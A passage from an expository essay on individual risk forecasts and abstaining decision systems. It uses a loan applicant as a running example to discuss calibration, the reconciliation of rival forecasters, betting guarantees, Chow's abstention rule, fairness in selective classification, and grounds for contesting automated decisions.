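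Höltgen recognises that this advice is harder to follow for someone with one loan application or one medical decision. On this view, we should justify a policy and not a single decision, and a person who makes only a few very serious choices, such as how to treat breast cancer, can't count on calibration across so few. A method's good record still gives that person some reason to take a high number seriously, but they may want to be more cautious than a bank. Barreñada and colleagues similarly argue that a model that improves results across a population is worth using, but that it should inform a doctor and patient's decision and not dictate it.

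Dawid rejects judging forecasts by how close they come to people's objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!" A forecaster assessing a prisoner for parole should instead state a personal probability that uses everything known about him, and others can check many such forecasts against what happens. A more detailed file makes the forecasts sharper but harder to check, so a legislature might reasonably limit risk tools to a short list of characteristics. Dawid adds that a person could then appeal on the grounds that the list left out something relevant to their case, but would need a good argument. Ana, for example, might mention her nine years in the same flat.

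### The objection in law

Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms conflict with the law's commitment to judging people as individuals. In one example, 99 percent of the audience at a concert got in without buying a ticket. You bought one, but a prosecutor charges you anyway because, statistically, you probably didn't. Your decision to pay made no difference to how the law treats you, and you face punishment for what other people did. If courts worked this way, people would also have less reason to obey the law.

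Geddes also describes a pedestrian injured by a ride-sharing car. In one version, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time identifies the car as an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80 percent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The probability is the same in both, but people regard the witness's evidence as a better basis for holding Uber liable. If market share were enough to establish liability, a smaller rival such as Lyft would have little reason to drive safely, because Uber would pay for its accidents.

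The objection can't be to all group statistics, because "right 80 percent of the time" is itself a statistic about the group of identifications the witness has made or might make. The testimony differs from the market shares because it depends on what happened. If the car had been a Lyft, the witness would probably have called it one, but the market shares would have been the same. By this standard, the forecast of 24 percent is unfair to Ana, because her nine years of paying rent had no effect on it. The tenancy forecast is fairer, although her 10 percent still depends on how other long-term tenants behaved.

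The concert and car examples also concern blame for something in the past. A bank that refuses a loan isn't punishing anyone, so the argument has less force in lending than in sentencing. Geddes doesn't call for a ban on algorithms in court, and leaves open whether they do more good than harm.

### Why data cannot supply Ana's own number

Suppose Dawid is wrong and each applicant has a true individual risk. A system would be individually calibrated if it stated that risk correctly for every applicant. Could a bank with enough data build such a system?

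If 48 of the 200 applicants default, the bank's records could fit either of two possibilities. Each applicant may have had a 24 percent risk of default, or 48 of them may have been certain to default and the other 152 certain to repay. To tell which was true, the bank would have to watch Ana take out the same loan many times in the same circumstances, and she will take it out once at most.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove that if no two cases are exactly alike, no test on a finite set of records can certify that forecasts of a quantity are individually calibrated. If a test sometimes passes a forecaster in one possible world, there is another possible world in which it passes the same forecaster at least as often, although the forecasts are badly wrong for practically everyone. No method of learning from data can guarantee individual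 calibration either, because such a guarantee would itself serve as a test.

There are two ways around the proof, and both have drawbacks. One is to assume that similar people have similar risks. This is plausible but usually hard to check, and it helps less as the number of recorded details grows. The other is to let the software draw each forecast partly by chance, so that it errs high or low as often as it should for every individual. Zhao and colleagues show that this is possible, and in a simulation where customers exploited a bank's mistakes, the bank lost less money with such a system. But they acknowledge that individual calibration means less here. The randomness comes from the software rather than the customer's future, and the guarantee disappears if someone averages many draws for one person to get a steady answer.

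*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) notes that guarantees for individuals usually require tools from outside machine learning. Two proposals still try to give individuals some assurance. One makes rival forecasters settle their differences, and the other makes a forecaster pay for mistakes.

### Making rival forecasters agree

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) accept that no one can know individual probabilities. But they argue that this doesn't allow two forecasters who accept the same data to simply agree to disagree.

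1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, say five points.
2. Divide these people into those for whom the first forecaster gives the higher figure and those for whom the second does.
3. In each of the two groups, compare both average forecasts with the share of people who actually default. The averages are more than five points apart, so they can't both be right.
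4. Take the largest error, allowing for the size of the group, and shift that forecaster's figures for the group until their average is correct. Then start again.

Each correction reduces the forecaster's squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If the two forecasts differ by more than ε for a share α of the population, some correction reduces this error by at least αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they can end only when the two forecasters agree about almost everyone. The amount of data the process needs does not depend on how many details the file holds about each person.

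The 24 percent forecast is 14 points too high for the long-term tenants and 21 points too low for the others. Correcting both errors settles the dispute, because it produces the tenancy forecast's figures of 10 and 45 percent. The squared error falls from 0.182 to 0.153.

The tenancy forecaster and a forecaster who looks only at jobs differ by more than five points for 80 people. Half of these people, including Ana, have long tenancies and new jobs. The tenancy forecaster gives them a 10 percent chance of default and the job forecaster gives them 42.5 percent, while 25 percent actually default. The other half have short tenancies and settled jobs. The tenancy forecaster gives them 45 percent and the job forecaster gives them 11.7 percent, while 30 percent default. Both forecasters are wrong about both groups, and after four corrections they agree on 25 percent for Ana's group and 30 percent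 for the other.

Then the procedure stops, because the two forecasters already agree to within five points elsewhere. They give 10 and 11.7 percent to the 80 people with long tenancies and settled jobs, of whom only 2.5 percent default. They give 45 and 42.5 percent to the 40 people with short tenancies and new jobs, of whom 60 percent default. An ordinary calibration check would now catch these errors, but comparing the two forecasters can't. Roth and colleagues openly say that they guarantee agreement but not accuracy. Every correction brings a forecast closer to the truth, but the corrections may end while the forecast is still well off.

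Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection that a man called Kasey might raise. If the two forecasts agree to within one point for 99 percent of people and Kasey is in the remaining 1 percent, he could ask why he should care that they agree about everyone else. They reply that because there are few people like Kasey, an institution can treat them well, for example by referring them to a panel of experts or acting on whichever forecast is better for the person. This suggestion is practical, and it lets the person benefit from doubt about the number. It would not help Ana once both forecasters had settled on 25 percent.

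The result limits how far a bank can use the reference class problem to defend its forecasts. If a rival forecast differs from the bank's for many applicants, the bank can't just reply that every probability is relative to a reference class, because the repayment records will show that at least one of the two forecasts needs correcting. But whoever makes the rival forecast needs access to those records, including outcomes for the applicants in dispute, and a bank has no repayment outcomes for people it turned away.

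### Making the forecaster bet

Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, try to protect people who act on a wrong probability, rather than to make the probability right for each person. They start from an old idea about probability, that someone who sincerely puts an event at 50 percent should be willing to take either side of an even bet on it.

In their example, Alice is deciding whether to use a medical product. She gains $10 if it works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of working, so using it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = $4 to her on average. But she worries that 50 percent is wrong in her case, so she proposes a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the product works and the forecaster pays her $6 if it doesn't. The forecaster should accept, because the bet is fair if the chance is 50 percent. If the product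 works, Alice has 10 − 6 = $4. If it doesn't, she has −2 + 6 = $4. She therefore gets the amount the forecast led her to expect, whatever her true chance was. If it was only 10 percent, she would have lost an average of 80 cents without the bet, and the forecaster loses an average of $4.80 by taking it.

In general the forecaster pays the person

b(Y − μ) − |b|c,

where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the stated probability, c is a margin of uncertainty that the forecaster may add, and b is the stake, which the person chooses. To remove all risk, the person sets b to their loss if the event happens minus their loss if it doesn't. A gain counts as a negative loss, so Alice's stake is −10 − 2 = −12. With no margin, the formula gives −$6 if the product works and +$6 if it doesn't, as before. If the forecaster gives "50 percent, plus or minus 5", the margin costs her 60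 cents, and she ends up with $3.40 either way. That is what she would expect on average if her chance were 45 percent, the least favourable figure in the range.

Zhao and Ermon prove that a forecaster can avoid losing money in the long run if stakes are capped, even though someone who already knows that the product won't work for them could bet just to collect the $6. Their algorithm adjusts its figures in response to past wins and losses, and its average loss per bet tends to zero whatever the bettors do, even if they choose their stakes after seeing the forecast. After T bets, the square of the average loss is at most of the order of √(log T / T). Halving the bound on the average loss itself therefore takes more than sixteen times as many bets, but in their experiments the losses came close to zero much sooner than the bound guarantees.

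One test of the idea used real records of flight delays from 2015 and simulated passengers. An airline predicts the chance that a flight will be more than 20 minutes late and sells insurance at those odds. At a stated chance of 20 percent with no margin, a passenger who wants $100 if the flight is late pays $25 if it is on time. Each flight has 1,000 potential passengers with different needs, and the airline charges the highest price at which it can sell 300 tickets. Some passengers ignore delays, some trust the airline's forecast, and cautious ones assume the worst and buy insurance if they can. The insurance made more of the cautious passengers willing to fly, so the airline could charge more. Its revenue rose, as did the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers.

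The size of that gain depends on how many real travellers assume the worst, which a simulation can't establish. But the scheme also addresses an airline's motive to understate delays, which calibration doesn't. Understating them becomes expensive if the airline has to sell insurance at its stated odds.

### A refused loan cannot settle a bet

The scheme could work for a borrower whom the bank accepts. Suppose her stated risk is 18 percent and, as for Ana, the loan is worth €2,000 to her if she repays it and a default would cost her €8,000, so her stake is €10,000. She pays the forecaster €1,800 if she repays and receives €8,200 if she defaults, which leaves her €200 better off either way. But she then has no financial reason to avoid default, and unlike a passenger, who can't delay a plane, she can stop paying. The forecaster would have to adjust later forecasts to cover its losses, and careful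 borrowers would probably bear some of the cost.

The scheme pays Ana nothing. The right stake depends on how much better or worse off she would be if the event happened. Once the bank has refused her, there is no loan to repay or default on, so the difference is zero, and so are the stake and the payment. She might still want to bet that she would have repaid, and at the bank's odds this would be a good bet for someone who trusts the 10 percent figure. But nobody could settle it, because a refused loan has no outcome, unlike a flight, which leaves on time or late whether or not a particular passenger is on it.

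The scheme also protects whoever chooses the action, which in Ana's case is the bank. If the bank could insure itself against the software company's mistakes, lending to Ana would cost it a certain €200 instead of an expected €200, and it would still refuse.

A loan at a higher price would be useful to Ana. At a 24 percent risk of default, the bank would break even if it earned about €1,263 from a repaid loan instead of €1,000. If Ana is confident that she will repay, she may think the loan is worth the extra €263. She would in effect be betting against the bank's forecast at the bank's own odds, and whether she repaid would settle the bet, though the higher price might itself make her more likely to default.

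## The view that an unsure system should not decide

The bank could also have a person review Ana's application instead of acting on the 24 percent. Many researchers recommend this whenever a system is unsure. The bank would need a rule for how unsure is too unsure, and the review helps Ana only if the person is likely to decide better than the system would have.

### Answering some cases and not others

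In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases on which it is sure enough. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe such a system as a model that makes predictions plus a score for how far to trust each one. If the score falls below a chosen cut-off, the system abstains. Researchers usually judge the system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. A higher cut-off lowers the coverage and, if the score is reliable, the error rate too.

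The bank's 1,000 past loans show the trade-off. An error here means that the 20 percent threshold would approve someone who defaults or reject someone who repays. If the system decides every case, it makes 289 errors, a rate of 28.9 percent. If it abstains on the 200 applicants with a stated risk of 24 percent, its coverage falls to 80 percent, and it makes 125 errors on the 800 cases it decides, a rate of 15.6 percent. The other 164 errors were wrongful rejections among the 200 applicants. Someone else must now decide those cases, and the system's lower error rate doesn't show whether that person will avoid the same errors.

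Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that abstains on its own mistakes first. In the example, the ideal system would use all 200 abstentions on errors, leaving 89 errors among the 800 answers, or 11.1 percent. They find that ordinary recalibration does little to narrow the gap between real and ideal systems, because it changes the scores but rarely their order. If the bank refers the fifth of applicants the system is least sure about, correcting an estimate from 24 percent to 18 will hardly change which applicants are referred. Recalibration matters more if the bank refers everyone within a fixed range of probabilities.

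### The band in which Ana gets a review

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out a rule for setting that range for machines that read printed characters. The system should abstain when both decisions have a higher expected loss than a review. For Ana's bank, let p be the probability of default, and let each loss be the shortfall from what the right decision would have earned.

1. Lending to someone who defaults loses €4,000, so the expected loss from lending is 4,000p.
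2. Rejecting someone who would have repaid forgoes €1,000, so the expected loss from rejecting is 1,000(1 − p).
3. A review costs €600. Assume for now that the reviewer always makes the right decision.
4. A review is cheaper than lending if 4,000p > 600, which means p > 0.15. It is cheaper than rejecting if 1,000(1 − p) > 600, which means p < 0.40.

The bank therefore lends below 15 percent, rejects above 40 percent and sends everyone in between to a human. At 24 percent, the expected loss is €960 from lending and €760 from rejecting, so the bank spends €600 reviewing Ana's application.

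The band is not centred on 50 percent, where the system is least sure what will happen. Whether an applicant with a 50 percent risk will repay is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the bank's decision is clear, because lending to him would lose it €1,500 on average. The decision about Ana is closer, even though her outcome is easier to predict. Many systems abstain whenever their confidence in the label is low, which matches Chow's rule only if both kinds of error cost the same. A system with a cut-off of 70 percent would not abstain on Ana, because it is 76 percent confident that she will repay. The bank would then reject her without a review.

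So far the rule has included only the bank's losses. Suppose Ana needs the loan to buy the flat she has rented for nine years, and a wrongful rejection would cost her €10,000 instead of the €2,000 assumed earlier. If the rule includes this loss too, the expected loss from rejecting is 11,000(1 − p), and a review is cheaper until p reaches about 0.95. The rule could also include the €8,000 that a default would cost her, which would raise the expected loss from lending and lower the bottom of the band.

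| Losses the rule counts | Stated risks sent to a human |
|---|---|
| The bank's only | 15% to 40% |
| The bank's, and Ana's €10,000 from a wrongful rejection | 15% to about 95% |
| The same, and Ana's €8,000 from a default | 5% to about 95% |

The forecast and the cost of review are the same in all three rows. If everyone in the sample of 1,000 stood to lose as much as Ana, the bank would review 300 people under the second row and reject no one automatically. Under the third row, it would review 600. A bank that promises human review "when the system is unsure" therefore promises very little unless it says whose losses it used to set the band.

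The bank could also take Ana's losses into account without a review. If no reviewer were available, counting her €10,000 loss would raise the threshold for rejection from 20 percent to about 73 percent, and the bank would lend to her.

The assumption of a perfect reviewer matters just as much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that a fixed charge for abstaining is a special case, in which whoever takes over always has the same expected loss. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) instead adds the reviewer's error rate to the cost of the review. Suppose Ana's reviewer gets one case in ten wrong, whether the applicant would have defaulted or repaid. With only the bank's losses counted, a review now costs

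600 + 0.1 × [4,000p + 1,000(1 − p)] = 700 + 300p.

The band shrinks to between 19 and 23 percent, and the bank rejects Ana without a review. If the reviewer is wrong more than one time in eight, the bank does best by reviewing nobody.

### The right to be an exception

Some writers think the person affected is owed this kind of care whether or not it benefits the decision-maker. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) start from the fact that any rule learned from data will be wrong for some people, through no fault of their own. No one can identify all these people in advance, because the rule would then be corrected to account for them. They argue that a decision-maker should therefore not presume that the rule suits a particular person. It may harm that person only if it has taken enough care to rule out that they are an exception, and it must take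 more care when the harm is greater.

Cen and Raghavan name three factors that determine whether a decision-maker has met this duty. Individualization is how much the rule uses relevant information about the person. A judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as that a defendant has dependants, but most automated rules accept only a fixed list of inputs. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the prediction however much information the rule uses. Harm determines how much individualization and certainty the decision requires. Their extreme example is a rule that decides at birth whether to confine a child for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even if the rule used everything anyone could know about a newborn, the prediction would be too uncertain to justify that harm.

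Someone who invokes this right doesn't have to show that the rule made a mistake. A defendant denied bail can never prove that they would have come to court. If the judge had followed a tool that flips a coin, the tool would be right about some defendants, but using it would violate every defendant's right. A careful decision can also turn out wrong without violating anyone's right. The right would suit Ana, who can't prove that she would have repaid but can point out that the bank asked about her tenancy and then ignored the answer.

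The right would also shift the burden of proof. Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on US employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the decision-maker neglected one of the three factors. The decision-maker can reply that a different decision would have required significant resources or disproportionately harmed others. The person can then propose an alternative that avoids both problems.

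They leave open how to measure harm. Their advice to choose the less harmful option when in doubt is easiest to follow where nearly all the harm falls on one person. They cite a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling that struck down mandatory death sentences because a court has to consider the individual offender. In lending, sparing the applicant may mean harming someone else. The applicant with a 50 percent risk of default has the most uncertain outcome, and if doubt alone decided, the bank would have to make a loan that loses €1,500 on average. The reply about harm to others would presumably protect the bank. So in lending, the right probably entitles people to a closer look at their case more often than to a loan.

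### Chance and ignorance

The value of a closer look depends on why the system is unsure. Cen and Raghavan use the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the event itself. If a forecast of tomorrow's temperature is based only on past years, knowing today's temperature would reduce its epistemic uncertainty. But the wind may still change overnight, and that uncertainty is aleatoric because nothing anyone could know today would remove it.

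Ana's forecast contains both kinds of doubt. The 25 percent figure, which took account of her tenancy and her new job, came from only 40 people. The wide margin of error around it reflects ignorance, and more records would narrow it. Even if the bank had a million such records and knew the rate was exactly 25 percent, it still wouldn't know whether Ana will fall ill next spring and miss her payments. A single figure such as "25 percent" doesn't show how much of the doubt is of each kind.

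The remedy for ignorance is to find out more, which is not the same as passing the case to a human. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models in medicine, treats asking for more information about a patient and handing the patient over to a clinician as separate options. A clinician who gets the same incomplete notes may do no better than the software until someone orders the missing test. (Language models often do neither: *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) found that most models diagnosed over 60 percent of the psychiatric cases that experts thought had too little evidence.)

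Asking more questions doesn't reduce uncertainty that comes from chance. Someone has to bear the risk, and the sensible responses change its size or who bears it. The bank could offer a smaller loan or charge more for it, or a regulator could decide that applicants should get the benefit of the doubt.

The bank earns nothing from the 200 applicants at 24 percent if it rejects them all. No reviewer can foresee every default, but one who could would let the bank lend to only the 152 who will repay. That would be worth an average of €760 per applicant reviewed, more than the €600 cost of a review. A reviewer who considers tenancies would approve the 120 long-term tenants, which is worth €300 per applicant reviewed. Considering jobs as well would raise that to €350. Neither covers the cost, so a bank that looks only at its own profit should not review these applicants. The tenancies are already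 on the form, and having the software use them would be much cheaper.

The line between chance and ignorance depends on what information can be obtained. The 24 percent looked like chance until someone thought of using the tenancies. Adding information can also increase ignorance, as when each new fact about Ana left fewer borrowers to compare her with. Cen and Raghavan treat a college's doubt about how well rejected applicants would have done as chance. That seems wrong, because the college could find out by admitting some of them, as a bank could by lending to some people above its threshold.

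### Groups that gain less from abstention

The case for abstention assumes that a system is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This can hold on average but not for some of the people it judges. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this with image and text models of the time, on five datasets in which a model could learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

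In all five datasets, average accuracy on the answered cases rose as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose less or fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the share of cases answered from 100 to 50 percent raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell. The model was wrong about most people in that group, and the more confident it was, the more likely it was to be wrong, so abstaining removed many correct low-confidence answers and left the high-confidence mistakes.

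Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how a model's confidence is distributed, abstention raises accuracy for groups where the model was already right more than half the time and lowers it for groups where the model was right less than half the time.

A system can harm people by abstaining as well as by answering when it shouldn't. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers loan applicants with thin or patchy credit histories, who are more likely to come from groups that lenders have served badly in the past. The system is less sure about these applicants, so it sends more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people can go through different procedures because the lender has more data on people like one of them.

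Sargeant and colleagues compare abstention, which hides an uncertain prediction from the loan officer, with what they call selective friction, which shows the prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. Friction keeps everyone in the same procedure and keeps the prediction, which may still be useful in a close case. But an officer may ignore the flag and follow the model, or may treat the flag as permission to overrule a prediction that favoured the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second possibility, and cite evidence that most human overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that are already better off.

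Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is easier to defend under UK equality law, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions, and no one has yet established that it does. In a well-known example of friction, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in 2016 that judges could use a secret risk-scoring formula in sentencing as long as written warnings came with the score. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more critical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to find a number hard to disregard once they have seen it.

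### Attempts to make abstention fairer

Jones and colleagues suggest fixing the model before letting it abstain. They trained models to reduce the error for whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. These models had similar accuracy across groups when they answered every case, and abstention then improved accuracy for all the groups at a similar rate. The method requires a record of which group each person in the training data belongs to, and many institutions don't have this information. It is also designed to equalize accuracy only on the cases the system answers, so one group could still face far more reviews than another.

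In *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), Schreuder and Chzhen describe a method that lets an institution set the share of each group that goes to a human. Among the cases the system answers, it gives every group the same rate of favourable predictions. The method can adjust an existing model without further data on outcomes. In their experiments, moderate rates of abstention removed the usual trade-off between this kind of fairness and accuracy.

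The guarantee covers only the system's own decisions, and Schreuder and Chzhen warn users not to overlook their assumption that reviewers are accurate and fair. Suppose the system decides 80 percent of cases in each of two groups and approves 60 percent of those. If reviewers then approve half of the referred cases from one group and none from the other, the overall approval rates are 58 and 48 percent, a gap that an audit of the software alone would miss.

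*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects to using confidence as the test at all, because it penalises small groups, for which there is little data. Its proposed system abstains only if there is enough evidence to rule out every prediction that could be applied to all people with the same characteristics. If a lender has many records of people like Ana, and they clearly show that some repay and others default, neither "will repay" nor "will default" fits them all, so the system abstains. If there are only a few such records, they may not be enough to rule out either answer, and the system gives one. This spares small groups extra reviews, but the system then abstains when outcomes vary by chance and decides when it has too little data, even though missing information is the problem a reviewer has some hope of remedying.

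In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) describe a system that abstains from predictions that look unfair as well as from uncertain ones, and gives the reviewer its reasons for suspecting unfairness. They tested it on predicting whether people have a high or low income, with the system answering 80 percent of cases. Ordinary abstention, based on uncertainty alone, reduced for white men the share of high earners wrongly rated as low earners. It increased that share for other groups, and the gap between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points. With the new method, the largest gap between any two groups was 20 points. Its accuracy on the cases it answered was 80 percent, compared with 83 percent for ordinary abstention.

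Two of their cases show how the system's reasons for abstaining can help a reviewer. In each, the system predicted a low income for a black woman in her thirties who worked in management, but abstained because it made this prediction more often for such women than for others of the same age and occupation. It also showed the reviewer the ten white men in the records who were most similar to her, most of whom had high incomes. In one case, many of the men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so the reviewer might reasonably keep the prediction. In the other, the men matched the woman in education and hours, so the reviewer had good reason to overrule it.

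Lenders and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers use these reasons well. Their system can also reverse a prediction without asking anyone if the prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, on the grounds that such a prediction is probably wrong. Anyone who thinks an unsure system should not decide will find this hard to accept.

### Institutions that only pretend to be unsure

A bank could use claims of uncertainty to turn away people it doesn't want as customers. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them openly, so it marks them as "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow and demanding that many give up. The records show few rejections, and the extra checks look like caution.

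Research shows that an institution could build a model that reports low confidence about people the institution chooses while still making the right predictions about them, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this. In a test on loan data, overall accuracy stayed at about 92 percent.

The same trick makes the model poorly calibrated. If a system reports 60 percent confidence for a set of people and is right about 94 percent of them, its stated confidence is too low. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an outside auditor check the model's calibration on a reference set of cases with known outcomes. The lender can use cryptographic methods to prove that the results come from the model it really uses, without showing the model to the auditor.

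Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits to this check. The reference set has to include enough people from the affected group, or the auditor will miss the problem. A failed audit should lead to further investigation, but it doesn't prove intent, since a model can be badly calibrated by accident. In lending, people who give up on a loan never produce a repayment record, so the auditor may have to find similar people who borrowed elsewhere. The audit also covers only the system's confidence, not the review, so a lender whose doubts are genuine can still make the review so burdensome that it works as a rejection.

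### Whether reviewers do better

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that a person who takes over a case decides it as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic lung disease, which can occur together. For the conditions that the AI had mostly got wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent of the time when they saw its mistaken predictions.

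Another group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they made a different kind of mistake: they failed to treat patients who needed it more often than clinicians working without AI did, especially if they had not used AI in their own practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that they understood that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition. Some may still have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, and a patient left untreated for that reason would have been better off if the clinician had worked without the AI.

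A real system would probably do worse in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11 percent of the total. A hospital doesn't know the true diagnoses in advance, so its system would show some wrong predictions.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an earlier experiment that found the opposite effect. People classified images on which a model had abstained. Those told only that the model had abstained were right 61.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for those told nothing about the model. Knowing that an image was hard may have made them concentrate. The results might differ because the people classifying images saw no predictions, whereas the clinicians often saw predictions about some of a patient's possible conditions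 but not others, which made it easier to infer something from a missing prediction. A loan officer who gets a file marked "uncertain" might react either way, so a bank would have to test its own procedure.

Abstention can also affect people whose cases the system does answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes abstained at random. The advice was equally good in both cases. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the adviser sometimes abstained, apparently because they found that adviser less tiring to deal with. Other participants tended to accept less. If loan officers resemble the self-described experts, they may question the remaining scores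 less after a bank introduces abstention, which is good for applicants only if those scores are reliable enough to justify less questioning.

How much a reviewer can add also depends on the task. A doctor can order another test, but Sargeant and colleagues point out that in lending and sentencing, the human who takes over has no more information about the future than the model had. Ana's reviewer would have to learn something that is not in her file, for instance by asking her why she changed jobs. A reviewer with ten minutes and the same form is unlikely to improve on the score.

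The time a review takes also matters. If Ana has to complete the purchase of her flat by the end of the month, a six-week review has the same effect as a rejection. Chow's rule can include the cost of waiting. Suppose that waiting would cost her €400, so that a review costs €1,000 in all. If the rule counts the bank's losses and the €10,000 she would lose from a wrongful rejection, lending to her at 24 percent has an expected loss of €960, so approving her at once would be better than making her wait. But the bank has no reason to count her €400 unless someone requires it to.

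It also matters whether Ana knows about the abstention. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the notice went to the clinician, and Lenders and colleagues' system gives its reasons to the reviewer. Data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but someone who doesn't know a system was unsure about her has less reason to ask for it. If the bank told Ana it had too few records of people in her position, she could send evidence of nine years of rent payments and the contract for her new job. If it told her it had plenty of records and about a quarter of such borrowers default, more paperwork would probably not help, and she might do better to ask for a smaller loan.

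## The view that confidence matters as grounds to contest a decision

The 24 percent alone gives Ana no grounds to contest the decision, because it doesn't show how close the decision was. Once the bank discloses its threshold of 20 percent, she can ask whether the forecast is accurate to within four points. It may well not be, since the records of 200 borrowers with files like hers are consistent with an underlying rate from about 18 to 30 percent.

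A bank might object that its threshold is a trade secret. But a competitor could learn from the 20 percent only that a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a good loan, not what either amount is. Ana could work out the same ratio, and might want to dispute it.

A narrow margin is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is too high. The underlying rate could be 28 percent as easily as 20. A wide margin can mislead people too. Suppose the bank has attached a stranger's unpaid debts to the file of another applicant, Ben, and puts his risk at 60 percent when it would otherwise be 6. Ben may wrongly conclude that an appeal is hopeless. The distance from the threshold shows how large an error it would take to change the decision, but not how likely such an error is, because the system calculates the risk as if everything in the file were true.

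### Two ways for a rejection to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues separate two complaints that Ana might have. One is that the bank misjudged the outcome. It wants to lend to people who will repay, and she would have repaid. The other is that the bank misjudged the evidence. Some share of all people with the same facts in their files default, and the bank's forecast is an estimate of that share. If the real share is below 20 percent, then under its own rule, the bank should have approved her, whether or not she would have repaid.

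| Real default rate for files like Ana's | Ana would have repaid | Ana would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | The rejection misjudges the outcome only | The rejection is correct on both counts |
| 18% | The rejection misjudges both | The rejection misjudges the evidence only |

Even if the real rate is 24 percent, most people rejected on such files have a true complaint about the outcome, but none of them can prove it. A complaint about the evidence is easier to support because it concerns records and methods that someone can examine.

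Both complaints are based on the bank's own aims and its own threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes over automated decisions end in negotiation rather than in court, and an institution can't easily dismiss standards it has already adopted. This approach leaves out some of the most serious objections, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the records reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that people can also contest decisions on those grounds.

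### Why an explanation rarely settles the matter

Researchers have mostly tried to help people contest decisions by explaining them. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found a rejected applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The model would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money doesn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model made a mistake, but the explanation doesn't show whether it was the rejection at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382.

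They also construct a case in which the rejection is right. A lender wants to approve people who are at least 50 percent likely to repay, but its faulty model approves those whose chance is between 25 and 75 percent. The model rejects an applicant with a 20 percent chance and would approve a very similar one with a chance just over 25 percent. The applicant can point to the inconsistency, but the lender should have rejected both.

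LIME and Anchors, two other popular methods, have the same weakness. LIME approximates the model for people similar to the applicant, using a weighted sum of their details. If it shows that a larger loan request improves the applicant's score, some forecasts for similar people are inaccurate, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors finds a few details that almost always determine the model's decision for similar people. If these conflict with a sound rule of thumb, some of those decisions must be wrong, but not necessarily the applicant's. Nearly every model makes some errors, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such findings are not enough to overturn a particular decision, even when the applicant's common sense is right.

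Huang and Grote, however, distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the stronger evidence needed to reverse a decision. They ask only that information meant to support a challenge meet the lower standard, by showing a serious possibility of error. The odd result at 1,382 arguably does that, and the system's own uncertainty might too. They note that uncertainty isn't really an explanation. It wouldn't tell Ana why the bank rejected her, but it could help her argue that the bank should reconsider.

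### When equally good models disagree

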